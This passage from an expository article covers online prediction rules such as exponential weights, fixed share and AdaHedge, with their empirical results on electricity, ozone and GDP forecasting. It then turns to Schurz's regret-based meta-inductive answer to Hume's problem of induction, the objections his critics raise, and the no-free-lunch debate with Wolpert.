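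Following the leader, which is equivalent to using an infinite learning rate, did as well as AdaHedge in many pools and beat it in eight of the 16. But in two pools its error was about 0.90, higher than the simple average's. With nine economic indicators instead of 33, following the leader beat AdaHedge in 11 of 16 pools, and the falling rate again beat the constant one by at most 0.03.

### When the best forecaster changes

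Fixed share, which returns a little weight to every forecaster in each round, should help on records where the best forecaster changes. The next table compares it with plain exponential weights. "Hindsight" means the best settings for the scored data, and "online" means the learner chose its settings from past costs alone.

| Data (RMSE) | Charging | Exponential weights, hindsight | Fixed share, hindsight | Exponential weights, online | Fixed share, online |
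|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovak demand, megawatts | errors | 30.5 | 27.0 | 31.1 | 27.8 |
| Slovak demand, megawatts | slopes | 28.2 | 27.2 | 28.2 | 28.5 |
| French demand, gigawatts | errors | 0.718 | 0.632 | 0.724 | 0.658 |
| French demand, gigawatts | slopes | 0.629 | 0.598 | 0.640 | 0.623 |
| Ozone, µg/m³ | errors | 22.46 | 21.89 | not tested | not tested |
| Ozone, µg/m³ | slopes | 21.47 | 21.35 | not tested | not tested |

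Fixed share cuts the RMSE on the electricity data by 9% to 12% when the learner updates its weights using errors. When the learner uses slopes instead, the gain is 5% or less, and on the Slovak data it disappears once the learner has to choose its own settings. A learner that uses slopes already spreads its weight over several forecasters, so it gains less from sharing.

Sharing also allows much higher learning rates. For the version that penalizes errors, the best rate rose from 4 × 10^(−6) to 2 × 10^(−3) on the Slovak data and from 3 × 10^(−6) to 5 × 10^(−5) on the ozone data. The best share on the Slovak data was 0.2 per day, which in the theory is the right share for a comparator that changes forecaster about every five days.

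The weights did not settle in any of the electricity runs that Devaine and colleagues plotted. In one GDP pool, the leading network stopped changing within a year, while in another it kept changing until the second quarter of 2012. AdaHedge's average error was similar in both pools, 0.53 and 0.56, so settling early brought little benefit.

### What these tests cannot show

Following the leader can do well on data that no adversary chose, such as weather and economic records, even though alternating costs make it lose about half a point per round. Its good results on GDP therefore don't show how it would do against spammers or rival traders who can study it. The same is true of the very high learning rates that did best on the electricity data.

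For most of the figures, the researchers also tuned the learning rates on the same data they used to score the rules. Mallet and colleagues tuned 18 rules this way on the same 96 days, and the gradient-based versions of exponential weights and fixed share all scored between 21.31 and 21.48. Differences that small can easily come from the tuning, especially for rules with two settings instead of one.

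The researchers reused the tuned settings on two other networks of stations. On one, exponential weights updated with the slopes of the costs had an RMSE of 21.05, against 21.90 for the best single model. On the other, the method did worse than the best single model, with an RMSE of 24.12 against 23.87, although the paper concludes that its methods always beat the best model. Both tests covered the same summer, and the second network shares many stations with the first.

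The number of independent records is also small. The published Slovak figures cover one hour of the day, and the French figures cover a single year. Ballarin and colleagues redrew each pool of networks 100 times. In all 16 designs, AdaHedge and following the leader each beat, on average, the single network that had done best on earlier data. The falling rate did so in nine designs and the constant rate in seven. Redrawing the networks guards against a lucky draw, but every repetition uses the same 48 quarters, which contain one recession.

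Records of 48 rounds are also too short to test the theorems. With K = 1,000 forecasters and costs between 0 and 1, the worst-case regret bound √(T ln K) is about 18 after T = 48 rounds, or 0.38 per round. For the falling rate 2√(ln K/t), Ballarin and colleagues also prove a regret bound that stops growing when costs depend on one another over time, provided this dependence fades and one forecaster always has the lowest expected cost. Even their bound for independent costs is at least 52 with 1,000 forecasters, which is more than the maximum possible regret of 48 over 48 rounds.

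## What does the guarantee justify about trusting past success?

Exponential weights favours whatever has done well so far, and philosophers have long asked whether anyone has good reason to do that. David Hume raised the problem in the eighteenth century. Logic alone doesn't justify induction, which means expecting observed patterns to continue, because the future can differ from the past without contradiction. The past success of induction doesn't justify it either, because expecting that success to continue is already induction. In 1957 Wesley Salmon showed that the same circular argument would support always expecting the opposite of what has happened before, because that policy has failed so far and so, by its own rule, will succeed from now on.

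In the 1930s Hans Reichenbach defended induction with a weaker claim, that it succeeds if any method does. Critics answered that a clairvoyant might predict events whose frequencies never settle. Reichenbach replied that we could use induction to recognise the clairvoyant's run of success, but he never made this precise. Gerhard Schurz makes it precise in *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019), using the regret theorem. He applies induction to prediction methods instead of events and calls this meta-induction. He claims only that it is optimal, and accepts that nobody can prove it reliable.

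Tom Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, lays out the argument roughly as follows:

1. Whatever happens, a rule that weights methods by their past success does about as well as the best method it can draw on.
2. So far, science has predicted better than its rivals, such as horoscopes.
3. The rule therefore favours science now, and people are justified in doing the same.

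The claim about the rule is a theorem, and the claim about science describes the past. Neither depends on an assumption about the future, so the argument avoids the circularity Hume identified in justifying induction. If a real clairvoyant joined the pool of methods, the rule would shift its weight to her.

### The rule and its learning rate

In Schurz's *In Search for Optimal Methods* (2023), each method predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the learner predicts a weighted average of these predictions. The cost must be convex, meaning that the cost of an average prediction is never more than the average of the predictions' costs. Schurz weights each method by exp(η_t × its total success), where success is 1 minus cost and η_t = √(8 ln K/t) for K methods. This is the total-score form of exponential weights, with a rate that falls on a fixed schedule. He bounds the regret per round after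 T rounds by 1.77√(ln K/T), and the inequality for falling rates lowers the constant to 1.06. With ten methods, the improved bound is 0.051 after 1,000 rounds.

The argument needs the total-score form, because the theorem is false for the step-by-step form at the same falling rate.

The argument depends less on the falling rate, since Schurz used a rule with no learning rate in 2008. His rule weights each method by the learner's regret against it and ignores methods that have done worse than the learner. Sterkenburg gives its regret bound as √(K/T) per round for K methods and T rounds. With 1,000 methods and 1,000 rounds, this bound is 1, which guarantees nothing, while the bound for exponential weights is 0.088.

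As with squared error, the rate can stay constant if the methods state probabilities and the cost is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the outcome. With a rate of 1, exponential weights is ordinary Bayesian updating from equal starting weights. The learner's probability for the whole history is the average of the methods' probabilities for it, so with K methods it is at least 1/K of the best method's. The total regret therefore never exceeds ln K, or about 2.3 for ten methods, however long the record.

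The theorem also holds when an adversary chooses the costs. Thorn and Schurz, in *Attractivity Weighting*, describe a learner that always copies one of ten methods, each accurate except when copied. If the methods take turns being copied and are otherwise perfect, each is right 90% of the time and the learner is always wrong. If the learner instead takes a weighted average of the methods, an adversary can spoil whichever has the most weight. But the weights stay nearly equal, so the learner's cost settles near 0.1 per round, the same as each method's.

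A learner who must answer yes or no can't answer with an average. Drawing the answer at random solves this only if the events don't depend on the draw, and Schurz finds that restriction unacceptable in an answer to Hume. He therefore replaces the single learner with a group of k learners who divide their answers in proportion to the weights. Rounding adds at most 1/(2k) to the group's average regret per round. The guarantee then covers the group's average, not any one member.

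### From the rule to trust in science

Several critics accept the theorem but doubt that it justifies trust in ordinary induction. Sterkenburg points out that a learner can favour a method without following it. With 100 rivals to science, Schurz's rate after 100 predictions is about 0.60. If science's total cost is 5 lower than each rival's, science has about 21 times the weight of any one rival, but the rivals together have 83% of the weight. If they agree with one another, the learner predicts roughly what they do. With a lead of 15, science has 99% of the weight. The argument therefore works only if science has been far better than its rivals, and Sterkenburg leaves open whether its record is that strong.

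He argues that even with such a record, the conclusion covers only the present. Science might start doing worse than a rival, and the rule, which compares total scores, would switch only after the rival had made up science's earlier lead. The argument justifies sticking with science for now, which he thinks may be the closest anyone can get to justifying induction. Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, replies with a meta-inductive method intended to justify general laws as well as the next few predictions.

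Long-run optimality alone doesn't justify any particular prediction. A learner could predict anything for the first 1,000 rounds and follow the rule afterwards, and its regret per round would still go to zero. Sterkenburg relies on the finite-time bounds to exclude such learners, but they do so only partly, because one arbitrary prediction adds at most 1 to the total regret, and with ten methods the guarantee allows a regret of 51 after 1,000 rounds.

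Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, found no convincing argument that carries the justification over from meta-induction to ordinary induction. *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction* also accepts the theorem but finds significant obstacles. The critics seem right that the justification is incomplete. The theorem limits a policy's total cost, which is a reason to adopt the policy. Anyone who adopts it will act on scientific forecasts if science's lead is large, but that is not a reason to believe that the next forecast will be accurate. The theorem also doesn't explain why science has done so well, an objection by Douven that Sterkenburg (2021) discusses in *On Explaining the Success of Induction*.

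### A pool of bad methods

The learner can match only methods whose predictions and past records it knows. If the pool consists of ten astrologers, the learner does about as well as the best astrologer. Schurz accepts this and recommends adding the rule to the best collection of methods one can find. Adding an eleventh method to a pool of ten raises the bound on total regret after 1,000 rounds only from about 51 to 52.

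New methods keep appearing, however, and Sterkenburg's follow-up, *The Metainductive Justification of Induction* (2022), argues that the learner must be optimal for an expanding pool. Schurz cites a theorem for pools that grow more slowly than exponentially. With K methods and T rounds, the bound on regret per round is of order √(ln K/T), so it goes to zero only if ln K grows more slowly than T. Schurz writes the condition as K/e^T going to zero, which is slightly too weak. A pool of e^(T/2) methods meets that condition, but ln K/T stays at ½.

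Shogenji raised a more serious objection, based on a puzzle that goes back to Nelson Goodman. For any future date, one can describe a method that predicts as science does until that date and predicts the opposite afterwards. Its record so far is identical to that of science, so science doesn't have a better record than every other conceivable method. Schurz replies that nobody has ever used such methods and that the learner doesn't need to track them one by one. A variant of his rule keeps records only for the basic methods, and in the long run it does as well as any method that switches among them, provided that the number of switches grows more slowly than T.

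Fixed share provides this kind of guarantee, but plain exponential weights doesn't, so the reply needs a different rule from the one in Schurz's main theorem. The guarantee also limits only the total cost, and doesn't determine which of two methods with identical records the learner should trust next.

Past success also justifies trust only if the records of it are true. Pitts argues that many religious believers reason meta-inductively because they trust prophets for their reported past successes. Schurz agrees that the theorem rules out no prophet in advance, but he rejects the reports because independent observers have not confirmed them. The regret bound covers only the reported costs, so false records can matter more than the choice of rule.

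### Averages over all possible worlds

In *No Free Lunch Theorem, Inductive Skepticism, and the Optimality of Meta-Induction*, Schurz (2016) calls David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem a radicalized version of Hume's scepticism. Every method that can't see the future has the same expected success when averaged over all possible sequences of events.

Three yes-or-no events can occur in eight different sequences. A forecaster who always predicts that the last event will repeat gets all three right on one sequence, two right on three sequences, one right on three and none right on one. Always predicting the opposite of the last event gives the same counts, as does every other yes-or-no rule, because exactly one sequence produces each pattern of hits and misses.

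This doesn't contradict the regret theorem. Averaging over all sequences is the same as tossing a fair coin for each event, so the best of K methods beats the others only by luck. The regret theorem limits how far the learner can fall behind that lucky method on each sequence, but it doesn't raise the learner's average success rate above one half.

Schurz objects that the uniform average is itself a strong assumption, because it makes the next event equally likely to be yes or no, whatever has happened before. A given rule is right at least 55% of the time on fewer than one in 10^21 of all sequences of 10,000 yes-or-no events. Worlds with usable patterns therefore hardly affect the average, although they are the only ones in which skill can improve predictions.

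Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, denies that his results depend on a uniform average. He argues that, loosely speaking, as many probability distributions over worlds favour one method as favour its rival. Schurz answers that this amounts to a uniform average over distributions instead of worlds. That seems right if the average runs over all distributions on whole sequences. But Schurz's own example averages over the possible biases of a coin and covers only a single toss. For two tosses, that average gives two heads a probability of 1/3 instead of 1/4, which favours induction.

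Wolpert also points out that for every distribution under which a meta-inductive rule does well, there is another under which the opposite rule does equally well. Schurz replies that the learner can add the opposite rule to its pool, and the theorem then guarantees that the learner does nearly as well as that rule. Wolpert accepts that many free-lunch theorems also exist, so the two disagree less about the mathematics than about whether an average over all worlds should guide anyone.

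The equal averages also depend on how the cost is measured. If the cost is the distance between prediction and event, a prediction of p has a cost of p when the event is 0 and 1 − p when it is 1. These add up to 1 for every p, so every prediction has the same average cost. With squared error, always predicting ½ has a cost of ¼ per round, while predicting 0 or 1 has an average cost of ½, so a cautious forecaster does better even when averaging over all possible worlds.

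### Changing environments

In a 2016 paper on choosing strategies in changing environments, Schurz and Thorn call a rule "access-optimal" if its average success catches up with that of the best method it can access. The benchmark is the best fixed method over the whole record, not the best method at each time. An access-optimal rule can therefore miss a lasting change, as plain exponential weights did in the game with one switch. Schurz's variant for switching methods sets a higher standard.

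As Schurz recounts it, their paper also recommends that a forecaster who believes a particular method suits her environment add it to the pool and keep using the weighting rule, instead of relying on the method alone. If she is right, the rule's success approaches that of her method, and if she is wrong, she still has the guarantee relative to the other methods in the pool.

Thorn and Schurz tested the 2008 version of the rule, which has no learning rate, on 20 data sets. The task was to judge which of two things ranks higher, such as which of two German cities has more people, from clues such as whether a city has a university. They compared the rule with Take-the-Best, which relies on the most accurate clue that gives an answer. Over 1,000 random orderings of each data set, Take-the-Best's average score exceeded the rule's by more than 0.01 at any stage on only four of the 20. When they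 added regression and two other ways of combining clues to the pool, the rule's average score quickly came close to that of the best method, usually regression. The random orderings contain no lasting changes and no deceivers, so these tests measure how much the rule's protection lowers its score in stable conditions, where that protection is least needed.
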